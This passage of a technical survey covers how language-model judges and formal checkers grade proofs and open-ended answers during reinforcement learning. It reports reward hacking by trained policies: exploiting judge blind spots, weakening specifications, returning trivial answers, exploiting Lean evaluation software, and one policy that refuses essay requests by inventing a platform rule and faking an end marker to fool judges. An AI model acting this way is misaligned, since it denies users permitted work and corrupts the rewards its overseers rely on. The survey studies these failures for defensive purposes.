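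The average relative gain in kappa was 26.4%, though the best model didn't improve and none reached 0.70. Part of the gain came from correcting overly generous grades. Kimi-K2.5's bias almost disappeared, but its root-mean-square error fell only from 2.84 to 2.65 points, so the standard deviation of its errors must have risen, from about 1.8 to 2.6. For Qwen3.5-27B, the standard deviation fell from about 2.3 to 1.9. MABGrader might therefore make one model better at ranking proofs during training and another worse.

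MABGrader also needs a reference solution and a marking scheme. Because the same model writes and rates the justifications, none of the eight is likely to mention a fault in the proof that the model can't detect.

### Rejecting a proof after one objection

Pessimistic verification accepts a proof only if several independent gradings all accept it. This makes sense because one correct objection invalidates a proof, however many gradings missed the fault.

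Suppose a judge has a 30% chance of noticing a gap each time it grades a proof. If the gradings are independent, at least one of eight will notice the gap 94% of the time, but a majority will notice it only about 6% of the time. Rejecting a proof when any grading finds a fault therefore catches more gaps, but it also means a single invented fault is enough to reject a valid proof. If each grading wrongly rejects 5% of valid proofs at random, only 66% of valid proofs will pass all eight.

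*Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests three versions of the method. The simplest grades the whole proof repeatedly. Another splits the proof into short sections and checks each one closely. The progressive version grades the whole proof, then its halves, then its quarters, and stops when it finds an error. With three levels, this takes at most seven checks.

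On 1,000 solutions to Olympiad-level problems, progressive checking raised the share of invalid proofs that GPT-5-mini rejected from about 66% (inferred from the reported scores) to 81.6%, but the share of valid proofs it accepted fell from 91.7% to 85.0%. Majority voting made almost no difference in a related test.

Mahdavi and colleagues had less success checking proofs step by step. Requiring every step to pass made their judge's acceptances more reliable, but the judge rejected so many valid proofs that its overall accuracy fell. The choice of model may explain some of the difference, since Huang and colleagues found that weaker models gained more from their method but also rejected more of the valid proofs.

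Some of those "valid" proofs turned out to be invalid. Huang and colleagues read samples of proofs that the benchmark labeled correct but progressive checking rejected:

| Judge | Serious error found | Minor error found | No real error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

Many of the false rejections counted against the stronger judges therefore come from mistakes by the human annotators, but Qwen3-30B-A3B's objections were almost all unfounded. The samples are small and the method's own developers reviewed them, though other mathematicians can check a specific error in a proof.

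Shao and colleagues use a much stricter version when searching for solutions to hard problems. For each problem, they start with 64 proofs and grade each one 64 times. The model then revises the best proofs using the grading reports, especially those describing faults. The search stops when a proof passes all 64 gradings or after 16 rounds of revision.

Experts assessed the top proofs for 24 problems from three competitions held in 2024 and 2025 and found complete solutions to 20. The proofs of these 20 had passed all 64 gradings. On the other problems, the model usually identified real faults in its own work. This doesn't rule out rarer faults, but it is good evidence that training on the judge's grades had not led to a crude exploit, because proofs using one would probably have passed the 64 gradings and then been rejected by the experts.

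### Eight gradings are not eight independent opinions

Pessimistic verification works best when gradings make independent mistakes. The last two stages of Kong and colleagues' judge provide a test. A single grading accepted 81.4% of valid proofs. If eight gradings were independent, and every valid proof had the same chance of passing, all eight would accept

> 0.814⁸ ≈ 19%

of them. They actually accepted 79.4%. For invalid proofs, a single grading accepted 23.0%. Independence would leave almost none after eight gradings, but 15.0% remained. Repetition removed only about a third of the false acceptances. The test set is small, but sampling error could not plausibly account for the difference between 19% and 79%.

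These figures fit a judge that gives nearly the same verdict each time it reads a proof. For example, it might always accept 79% of the valid proofs and reject the others about nine times in ten. Its mistakes would then depend mostly on the proof rather than on chance.

It is possible to estimate how many independent opinions the eight gradings are worth. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses the formula

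> effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. If φ is 0, every vote counts in full. If φ is 1, the whole panel is worth one vote.

Let p be the chance that the judge accepts a particular proof in one grading. The chance that one grading accepts the proof but at least one of the other seven doesn't is p − p⁸. This is at least p(1 − p), the random variance between gradings of that proof. Averaged over valid proofs, p is 0.814 and p⁸ is 0.794, so the difference is 0.020. The total variance of the verdicts is 0.814 × 0.186, or about 0.151. At most 13% of the variance is therefore random, so φ, the correlation between gradings, is at least 0.87. Eight gradings of a valid proof are worth at most about 1.1 independent votes. For invalid proofs, the same calculation gives a φ of at least 0.55 and at most about 1.7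 votes.

Using different models as judges may help, but they share errors too. Kohli tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, comparing their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, whereas independent judges would have reached about 94%. Judging ordinary sentences is more subjective than checking a proof, so the exact figures may not apply to proofs.

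Results on proofs are similar. Mahdavi and colleagues found that combining different judges generally did not beat the best single judge at choosing proofs. They also had GPT-5 grade 48 proofs of two hard Olympiad problems. All 48 had critical errors, but GPT-5 passed seven of them. Taking the majority of five gradings did not fix this, and neither did giving GPT-5 a correct solution.

### What this means for a policy in training

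Requiring eight acceptances changes which faults a policy can exploit. Suppose it writes a batch of 1,024 proofs containing two kinds of fault. A single grading misses one kind half the time and the other 95% of the time, with each grading of a given proof independent:

| Fault | Proofs with the fault | Rewarded after one grading | Rewarded after eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed 50% of the time | 10 | 5.0 | 0.04 |
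| Missed 95% of the time | 5 | 4.8 | 3.3 |

With one grading, proofs with either fault receive about the same number of rewards. With eight, proofs with the fault that the judge occasionally notices receive almost none, while proofs with the other fault still receive about 70% as many as with one grading. Pessimistic verification therefore protects well against random oversights but leaves the judge's consistent blind spots, which a policy can learn to exploit.

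Each remaining false acceptance can also have a larger effect, since GRPO gives an accepted proof more weight when fewer others in its group pass. The model may still learn to exploit the judge more slowly overall, because fewer groups contain a false acceptance.

Grading a proof many times doesn't help with consistent false rejections either. Kong and colleagues' judge seems to reject about a fifth of the valid proofs nearly every time. If those proofs share a valid method, this could steer a policy away from it.

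A stronger judge can reduce exploitation, as *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* found in medical and science tasks. Even with the stronger of its two training judges, a panel of other models rejected 15–28% of the criteria for which the policy newly earned credit. The policy kept benefiting from the judge's mistakes, but that share didn't rise during training. The panel may also have missed errors that it shared with the training judge.

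## Formal proof checking as a replacement for the judge

Instead of improving the judge, developers can replace it with a proof checker, which tests every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. The proof must be written in a formal language rather than in prose.

### How a checker reads a proof

Lean is the most popular of these languages among mathematicians, according to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. Its users share a library, Mathlib, with nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can cite. Here is the odd-number problem in Lean:

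```
theorem sum_odd (n : ℕ) :
    ∑ i ∈ Finset.range n, (2 * i + 1) = n ^ 2 := by
  sorry
```

The first line names the theorem and declares n to be a natural number. In the second, `Finset.range n` stands for the numbers from 0 to n − 1. As i runs through them, 2i + 1 takes the values 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 2n − 1. The theorem is that these values add up to n². In Lean, 0 is a natural number, so the statement also covers n = 0, where both sides are 0.

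As Abramov (2025) explains in *The Math Is Haunted*, `sorry` is a placeholder that closes any goal without proving it, so training must not reward proofs that contain it.

Lean expands a proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks them. The circular proof fails at the inductive step because "by the formula" relies on the claim for k + 1, which hasn't been proved yet. Writing "clearly" can't replace a missing step. An author can ask Lean to fill in an easy step, but Lean then has to find the elementary steps itself, and the kernel checks those too.

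The kernel accepts proofs by induction, by telescoping, and by writing the sum forwards and backwards equally readily, because it has no reference solution to compare them with.

### Checking 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is a statement about where a function closely tied to the prime numbers equals zero. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

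*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the next day, although no expert could grade a proof of that length in a day. They confirmed that the formal statement was right, that the code compiled and proved exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accepted the proof.

The checking was quick. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists a run in which the checker con-leche accepted about 1.47 million definitions and theorems in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. Another checker, nanoda, took 28 minutes.

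On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, also written with Claude. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes separate checks of both versions, which found no errors. Six checkers accepted the shorter version.

A formal checker's verdict doesn't become less reliable as a proof gets longer, so a policy gains nothing by hiding a gap in a long calculation. Judges, by contrast, have accepted a page of faulty coordinate algebra.

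Writing formal proofs has also become much faster. Hales recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and had 500,000 lines. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. This weakens the argument that formal languages can't cover most proofs and that those proofs will therefore need a judge. But these were large projects on single theorems, and a training run has to check thousands of ordinary proofs affordably.

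### Bugs in the checker

A checker is software, and a policy could in principle exploit its bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, and Lean's kernel accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel failed to check part of certain definitions. A proof could use this bug to derive a contradiction, from which any statement follows. In training, such an exploit would earn full reward on every problem.

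An older version of nanoda accepted the disproof too, because of an unrelated bug that its developers had already fixed. The Lean team pushed its own fix an hour after receiving the report. A later search with an OpenAI model found more mistakes in the kernel, all of which nanoda caught. Independent checkers therefore seem to share fewer errors than language-model judges, although the Collatz case shows that two of them can accept the same invalid proof.

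According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, two of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

Breitner (2026), who wrote con-leche and describes its development in *Riemann con leche*, has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unprompted. However, the policy in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* learned to exploit the software that evaluated its Lean proofs, so developers have to secure the whole evaluation system, including the parts around the kernel.

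### Whether the formal statement matches the problem

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not whether that statement expresses the intended problem. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the blog Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. A Lean version stated for all natural numbers looks right but is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

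The odd-number problem can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose someone writes 2 * i − 1 instead of 2 * i + 1. For n = 1, the sum is then 2 × 0 − 1, which Lean evaluates as 0 because subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero. But n² is 1, so the statement is false. Every attempt to prove it fails, so the policy learns nothing from it.

A statement that is too weak does more damage. If the policy has to prove only that the sum is at least 0, a one-line proof earns full reward, and the policy learns to write one-line proofs.

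The Riemann hypothesis was a favorable case for formal proof checking. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reported a formal statement of it before anyone had a proof. The statement, which takes one line of Mathlib, is that if the zeta function is 0 at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement.

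Other statements are much harder to check. The Xena post describes a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

A formal proof can also establish less than the paper it accompanies. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its mathematical results in October 2026, and in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but an automated reward that checked only whether the code compiled would give those papers full marks.

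### Translating a written proof

To grade written proofs with Lean, developers would have a language model translate them. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* that the model can correct a faulty proof while translating it. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a "proof" that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. It factorized the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and relied on both factors being nonnegative. The factorization is wrong, and x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1. The model found the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a Lean proof that compiled.

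If this were a training reward, the wrong written proof would earn full marks. The translator revises its code until Lean accepts it, but the code does not have to follow the original argument. In another example, the model replaced a valid proof about matrices with a different valid proof. The verdict was still right, but nothing had checked the original proof's reasoning.

A better translator can make the grade less informative, because it may also repair more invalid proofs. Suppose it formalizes 90% of valid proofs and repairs 60% of invalid ones, so that those pass too. By the earlier odds formula, a pass then multiplies the odds that the written proof is valid by 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, half the factor for GPT-5.5-xhigh on VerifierBench. If the rates rise to 99% and 90%, the factor falls to 1.1. These rates are invented, but a capable model could repair almost any proof of a result as easy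 as the odd-number formula, including the "clearly" proof.

A weak translator causes the opposite error, where the policy loses reward for a correct proof. The translator may fail to formalize the proof because the argument is hard to express or because Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions.

The same mismatch occurs in research. In September 2026, OpenAI published a written paper with a Lean proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. Bastounis and colleagues compared the two and found that one estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and is therefore weaker. For another estimate, both the bound and the argument differ. The researchers don't say the paper is wrong. The Lean code proves the theorem but doesn't check the paper's argument for it. They chose their examples to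 show mismatches, so the examples don't show how often mismatches occur.

The translator could instead be required to preserve every step, so that a gap in the written proof remains a gap in the Lean version. Someone would then have to check that each formal step means the same as the written one. If a language model does this, it is again acting as a judge, though its task is narrower than grading the whole proof.

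The alternative is to have the policy write Lean directly. This avoids translating the proof, but the reward then doesn't measure how well the policy explains its mathematics. A formal proof can be complete when the readable version isn't. The formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis was complete, but Rubinstein's written guide to it, which had reached 265 pages by November 22, still rested on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove.

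### Checking each step of an argument in words

*Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses formal checks to train models on logic problems posed in ordinary language. Its method, PROOF-R1, has the policy list its reasoning as separate steps, each with a conclusion, the facts it depends on, and the logical rule that connects them.

To check a step in a proof, a program called a solver looks for a case in which the step's premises are true and its conclusion is false. If no such case exists, the step is valid. Suppose that all managers and engineers have access to a building, and that Alex is not a manager. The solver rejects the conclusion that Alex lacks access, because Alex may be an engineer. It would accept the conclusion that Alex has access if the premises included that Alex is an engineer.

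A step scores 1 if it passes every check. It scores 0.3 if it is valid but cites the wrong rule or makes no progress, 0.1 if it has the right format but doesn't follow logically, and 0 if the format is wrong. Later steps can rely only on the premises and on conclusions that have passed.

PROOF-R1 also gives credit for a correct final answer only to the steps that the answer depends on, whereas ordinary GRPO spreads that credit over the whole response. Padding a response with true but irrelevant steps therefore earns no credit for those steps.

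Zhang and colleagues tested both parts by removing each in turn. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on hard problems, where the rule verification rate measures how much of the reasoning passes the checks:

| Training | Correct answers | Rule verification rate |
|---|---|---|
| Without the solver's checks | 90.3% | 57.7% |
| Without limiting credit for the answer | 89.6% | 85.7% |
| Full method | 92.6% | 90.2% |

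Removing the solver's checks lowered accuracy by only 2 points but lowered the rate of verified reasoning by more than 32. A reward based on final answers would hardly have reflected the difference. The rate of verified reasoning is measured with the same kind of check as the reward, which would be a serious weakness if a language model did the checking. It matters less here because a solver that finds no counterexample has proved the step valid.

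The gains carried over to FOLIO, a set of logic problems that require rules absent from the training problems. The rule verification rate there rose from 38.9% to 59.7%, and accuracy from 88.9% to 90.9%.

PROOF-R1 largely avoids the problem of translation because its problems supply their premises in formal logic as well as in words. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such problems leave out ambiguity and unstated background knowledge, both of which are common in written proofs. The solver also doesn't check any free-form analysis that the policy writes before its listed steps.

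### Gaming a formal specification

Software verification shows how a policy can behave when a formal checker supplies the reward. Developers write a specification, which states what a program must guarantee, and a verifier proves that the program meets it for every input. A policy can hack the reward by weakening the guarantee, excluding difficult inputs, or adding an assumption that the verifier accepts without proof.

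Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, add an audit that overrules the verifier. It compares the submitted specification with the original and looks for unproved assumptions. The score is

> s = Ω − 1 × [audit failed] − 3 × [unproved assumption] + 2 × [verified honestly]

Each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Ω is the weighted share of the required facts that the verifier could prove. It gives partial credit, so GRPO can learn from a group in which no program passes completely. The list of required facts is fixed in advance, because a policy could otherwise raise its share by setting itself trivial ones. The resulting order is:

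| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof, specification unchanged | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
| Assumes what it should prove | −2 or less |

Cheating that the audit detects therefore always scores below an honest attempt. On unseen problems from DafnyBench, a collection of verified programs, the share of programs that passed rose from 66.1% to 93.5%, compared with 71.0% under a simple pass/fail reward. In a separate task, the policy had to fix real software issues, and the share of fixes that passed each project's own hidden tests rose from 59.6% to 72.5%. Those tests don't depend on the verifier, so this gain is good evidence that the policy's work improved along with its reward.

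But an audit of this kind can't help if the original specification is too weak. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained a model on programming problems in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The average reward on unseen problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581 out of 1. Programs that altered the specification received no reward, but the policy still found easier ways to score.

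One problem's specification required only a nonnegative result, so the policy returned 0. Another problem asked for the area of a farm and included a function that computed it, so the policy called the function. Both programs met their specifications, so the verifier correctly passed them. Tan inspected only five problems closely, enough to show how the policy earned undeserved rewards but not how much of the increase came from them.

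Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate a wider set of 2,334 problems for difficulty, for how faithfully the specification matched the task, and for how much of the solution the specification gave away. Only 1,149 passed. Training on these raised the reward from 0.003 to a peak of 0.247 before it fell to 0.097. The new problems were also harder and came from more sources, so the drop from the earlier scores doesn't measure how much cheating there had been. In a further experiment, a larger model could use the verifier's error messages to make up to four attempts, and the share of verified programs rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

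The filter reintroduces a language model's judgment, but this judgment is easier to check. The model rates each specification once, before training, whereas a proof judge grades every attempt. Experts can review the ratings without reading any of the policy's proofs, and for the odd-number problem they would only need to check a two-line statement.

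## Judging open-ended reasoning when there is no reference solution

A formal checker needs a statement that a program can test, and most open-ended questions don't have one. Nobody can write a Lean theorem that captures good advice for a patient or the best experiment to settle a dispute in biology. Tasks like these, and essays, also have no answer key, and two very different answers can both be good.

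The odd-number problem has an open-ended version too: explain to a twelve-year-old why the first n odd numbers add up to n². One good answer starts with a single dot and adds borders of 3, 5 and 7 dots to build larger and larger squares. Another writes the sum forwards and backwards and adds the columns. A judge might grade both with a rubric like this:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Shows the pattern in an example | 2 |
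| Gives a reason that works for every n | 5 |
| Uses a picture or a familiar object | 3 |

The reward is the weight of the criteria that the judge credits, divided by the total weight.

This reward can go wrong if the judge misapplies the rubric, for example by awarding the 5 points for the reason to an answer that only draws the dots for n = 1, 2 and 3 and says the pattern obviously continues. It can also go wrong when the judge applies the rubric perfectly. Suppose an answer meets all three criteria, but runs to four pages and adds that the first n even numbers also add up to n² (they add up to n² + n). It still gets full marks, because no criterion penalizes false remarks or length.

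### Whether checking is easier than producing

Using a judge without a reference solution makes sense if checking an answer is easier than producing one. This is clearly true for formal proofs, since a small program can check a proof that took an advanced model to find, but it is less clear for proofs in prose.

Kong and colleagues compared the two skills on 31 doctoral-exam problems. Ten models, one of them at two settings, wrote proofs for the problems and also graded 91 existing proofs. The overall judging score is the harmonic mean of a model's scores on valid and invalid proofs, so it is low if either one is low. These are four of the eleven results:

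| Model | Proofs written correctly | Score on valid proofs | Score on invalid proofs | Overall judging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 62% | 53 | 64 | 58 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51% | 96 | 47 | 63 |
| GLM-5.2 | 36% | 82 | 58 | 68 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6% | 96 | 32 | 49 |

Skill at writing proofs had a rank correlation of only 0.21 with the overall judging score. Better provers were better at rejecting invalid proofs (0.78) but tended to accept fewer valid ones (−0.49), and these tendencies largely cancel out.

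Developers shouldn't assume that the best prover is the best judge. GLM-5.2 had the highest judging score but proved only about a third of the problems. The correlation of 0.78 suggests that proving skill helps a model find errors, but some of it may reflect strictness, since a model that rejects more proofs of every kind will also reject more invalid ones. The scores take the judge's reasons into account, which limits how much a judge can gain by inventing objections.

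The correlations compare models with one another, not the two tasks, so they don't show whether checking a proof is easier than writing one. The results for gpt-oss-120b, the weakest prover, are more informative on that point. It proved only 6% of the problems, but its grades were a weak signal of validity. It accepted about 96% of the valid proofs and at most 68% of the invalid ones, so its acceptance raises the odds that a proof is valid by a factor of at least 1.4.

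Kong and colleagues also found that a model can avoid a type of error when writing proofs and still miss it when grading them. Reasoning and structural errors caused 30% of the failures in GPT-5.5-xhigh's own proofs, but 88% of the invalid proofs it wrongly accepted contained such errors. The comparison is rough because other models wrote many of the proofs it graded and may make these errors more often.

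Even a clear advantage for checking proofs might not carry over to essays or advice. A judge can reject a proof after finding one false step, but a mediocre essay may have none, in which case the judge has to weigh its qualities against one another.

### When the judge credits what the answer lacks

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measures both ways a rubric reward can fail. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers with the same rubrics but took no part in training.

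Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the policy had just begun to earn credit, and calculated

> exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members reject / weight of all new credits

If the policy earns credit for 100 new criteria of equal weight and the whole panel rejects 39 of them, the rate is 39%. With GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the rate was much lower and did not rise. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same increase on medical questions with the weak judge.

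The rise could be partly due to noise in the judge. A noisy judge credits some criteria by chance at every checkpoint, and once a policy stops improving, these chance credits make up a larger share of the new ones. But the policy also got worse on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Its score peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain.

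The researchers sorted 53,447 cases of undeserved credit by cause, with GPT-5.4 describing what went wrong in each. In 36%, the criterion asked for several things and the answer supplied only some of them. In 35%, the judge credited the answer with something it hadn't stated. In the remaining 29%, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required point. Judges of written proofs make a similar mistake when they overlook a missing argument.

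GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of causes was nearly the same for both. A better judge makes fewer of these mistakes, but they seem to be of the same kinds.

### Longer lists of rules

The judges in that study checked all of a question's criteria in one call, and the rubrics the researchers analyzed averaged about 26. Long lists may make a judge less careful. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues had judges check responses against a single rule and then against a larger set containing that rule.

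In one case, a parent asks whether a 10-year-old can safely take melatonin for sleep. The response calls it generally safe, suggests trying it for a few weeks, and doesn't mention seeing a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that the response broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but found no violations when it checked all 57 rules together.

The two verdicts can't both be right, but the inconsistency alone doesn't show which is wrong. Liao and colleagues found that judges were almost always more lenient with the longer list, and that every model they tested became less consistent as the list grew. Clearer rules and further training of the judge reliably helped, but prompting it to reason in a structured way did not.

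The judges were looking for violations, so the result applies most directly to the parts of a rubric or marking scheme that deduct points. Checking each criterion separately would avoid the problem, but a batch of 1,024 answers with 26 criteria each would need over 26,000 calls to the judge.

### When every criterion is met and the answer is worse

To test the rubrics themselves, the study of rubric-based training had the panel compare answers from before and after training, first with the rubric and then without it. For the medical policy trained with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of questions when using the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% without it.

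The panel's ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what changed:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The same panel gave both sets of verdicts, so a weak training judge can't explain the reversal. The loss of conciseness is debatable, because some readers want thorough answers and language models may be biased toward certain lengths. The fall in factual correctness is harder to excuse in medical advice.

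One likely cause is that listing what an answer should contain is easier than listing everything that could be wrong with it. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, carried 90.2% of the weight in a sample of the training rubrics. Criteria that required the judge to verify a claim, or required something to be absent, carried 8.6%. After training, the policy met 42.5% of the presence criteria, up from 27.6%, while its score on the others fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers became longer and contained more false claims. These are correlations, and the researchers didn't test whether rubrics with more penalties would prevent the decline.

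Others have tried changing the rubrics. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in them before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly omits some criteria at each training step, so the policy doesn't keep optimizing for the same list. Dropout could make it harder to exploit a particular criterion, but it can't penalize a fault that no criterion covers.

### Correct answers that the references leave out

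A list of reference answers can be incomplete in the same way as a rubric, even for short factual questions. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, had people label 141 language model answers as correct or wrong. Exact matching against the references accepted none of the 26 wrong answers, but it also rejected 48 of the 115 correct ones, or 42%. Some of these correct answers were paraphrases, some were missing from the list, and in some cases the reference was partly wrong. A looser rule, which accepted any answer containing a reference, rejected 19 correct answers and accepted 2 wrong ones.

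A language model judge can still mark down correct answers if it has only the same references. Feng and colleagues collected 26 factually correct answers that a dataset had marked wrong. Judges with only the references gave them average scores of about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, while judges with relevant facts from outside sources gave them between 0.65 and 0.78.

Their own grader, FactForm, accepts an answer that matches a reference and otherwise checks it against Wikipedia passages. It searches for these using only the question, so the answer can't affect which passages it finds. On new questions, it took an average of 0.08 points off correct answers, compared with 0.20 for a pass/fail judge with only the references. But it also gave wrong answers an average of 0.07, compared with 0.03 for the other judge. This trade-off may be good for a benchmark, but it is riskier in training, where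 a policy can learn to produce the wrong answers that score well. A new research question may also have no relevant Wikipedia passage.

### Planting a known bias in a judge

In ordinary training on open-ended tasks, nobody knows an answer's true quality or all of the judge's biases, so it is hard to tell when reward hacking begins. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by adding a known bias. Their system, CHERRL, calculates the reward as

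> reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × [answer has the favored feature]

The bracketed term is 1 if a second judge detects the feature and 0 otherwise. The feature was particular words, a blessing-like tone, praise of the answer itself, or a rigid format. If the reward rises while the ordinary judge's score stays flat or falls, the policy is exploiting the bonus.

The policy, Qwen3-4B, learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, though at very different times. The researchers wanted to know whether this depended on how often each feature appeared in good answers early in training. They measured this with an odds ratio, which is above 1 if the feature is more common in good answers than in poor ones:

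| Task | Favored feature | Odds ratio | Step when hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Following instructions | Rigid format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Medical questions | Blessing-like tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical questions | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

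In both tasks, hacking started later when the odds ratio was lower. Wang and colleagues suggest that a feature common in good answers spreads as the policy learns the task, while ordinary training discourages a feature common in poor ones. They suspect that the policy rarely produced the feature in the two runs without hacking. This fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that exploitation depends on both how often a policy produces a pattern and how often the judge accepts it.

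After the policy had found a bias, the difficulty of producing the favored feature affected how quickly that feature spread. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B could produce the favored words every time but the rigid format only 66% of the time, and the format spread much more slowly once hacking began.

Hacking also damaged the policy's performance. On HealthBench, ordinary training raised its score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. A general benchmark graded by another language model might not detect this damage. On Arena-Hard, the policy that learned self-praise in the instruction task scored 10.5, while the policy trained without a bonus scored 8.5. The researchers suspect that the benchmark's judge also favors the habits the policy had learned.

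CHERRL uses a single small policy and an artificial bonus that never changes. Its score without the bonus also comes from a language model, so that score shows when the planted bias starts to dominate but not how good the answers really are.

### A policy that deceives the stronger judge too

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a more serious problem with using a second judge. They treated gpt-oss-120b as the standard of quality and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores, which ran from 0 to 9. Some judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. The researchers then used each judge to train policies on general requests and graded the results with gpt-oss-120b.

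Every policy trained with a judge that didn't reason ended up severely reward hacking. Its grades from the training judge kept rising, but its grades from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. Larger judges delayed the reward hacking but didn't prevent it.

Policies trained with the reasoning judges also earned high grades from gpt-oss-120b. But when the researchers read the outputs of one of them, a version of Llama-3.1-8B, they found that it had stopped doing what users asked. In one example, the user asks for a 350-word essay about habits. The policy refuses, claims that a platform rule forbids essays, and writes a marker suggesting that the response has ended. It then praises the refusal and invents a detailed rule against this request. The researchers inspected about 100 of the policy's outputs and found the same strategy in all of them.

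The judge's instructions already warned against such tricks. The researchers added rules aimed at this particular one, but gpt-oss-120b still didn't recognize it.

The Llama policy also deceived GPT-4.1, which had played no part in training. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the policy scored 89.6% on Arena-Hard's creative writing tasks, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs, also learned to deceive judges. It scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts.

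A second judge's rising grades can therefore mislead developers here, as they can with proofs. The reasoning judges learned from gpt-oss-120b's own reasoning, so it isn't surprising that they shared a weakness with it, but GPT-4.1's grades suggest that the weakness is more widespread. A panel of judges can mislead developers in the same way. If the exploitation rate counts only answers that every member rejects, an answer that fools even one member passes as a real improvement.

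A judge's accuracy on a fixed test didn't predict these outcomes either. In the table, 100 means perfect agreement with gpt-oss-120b:

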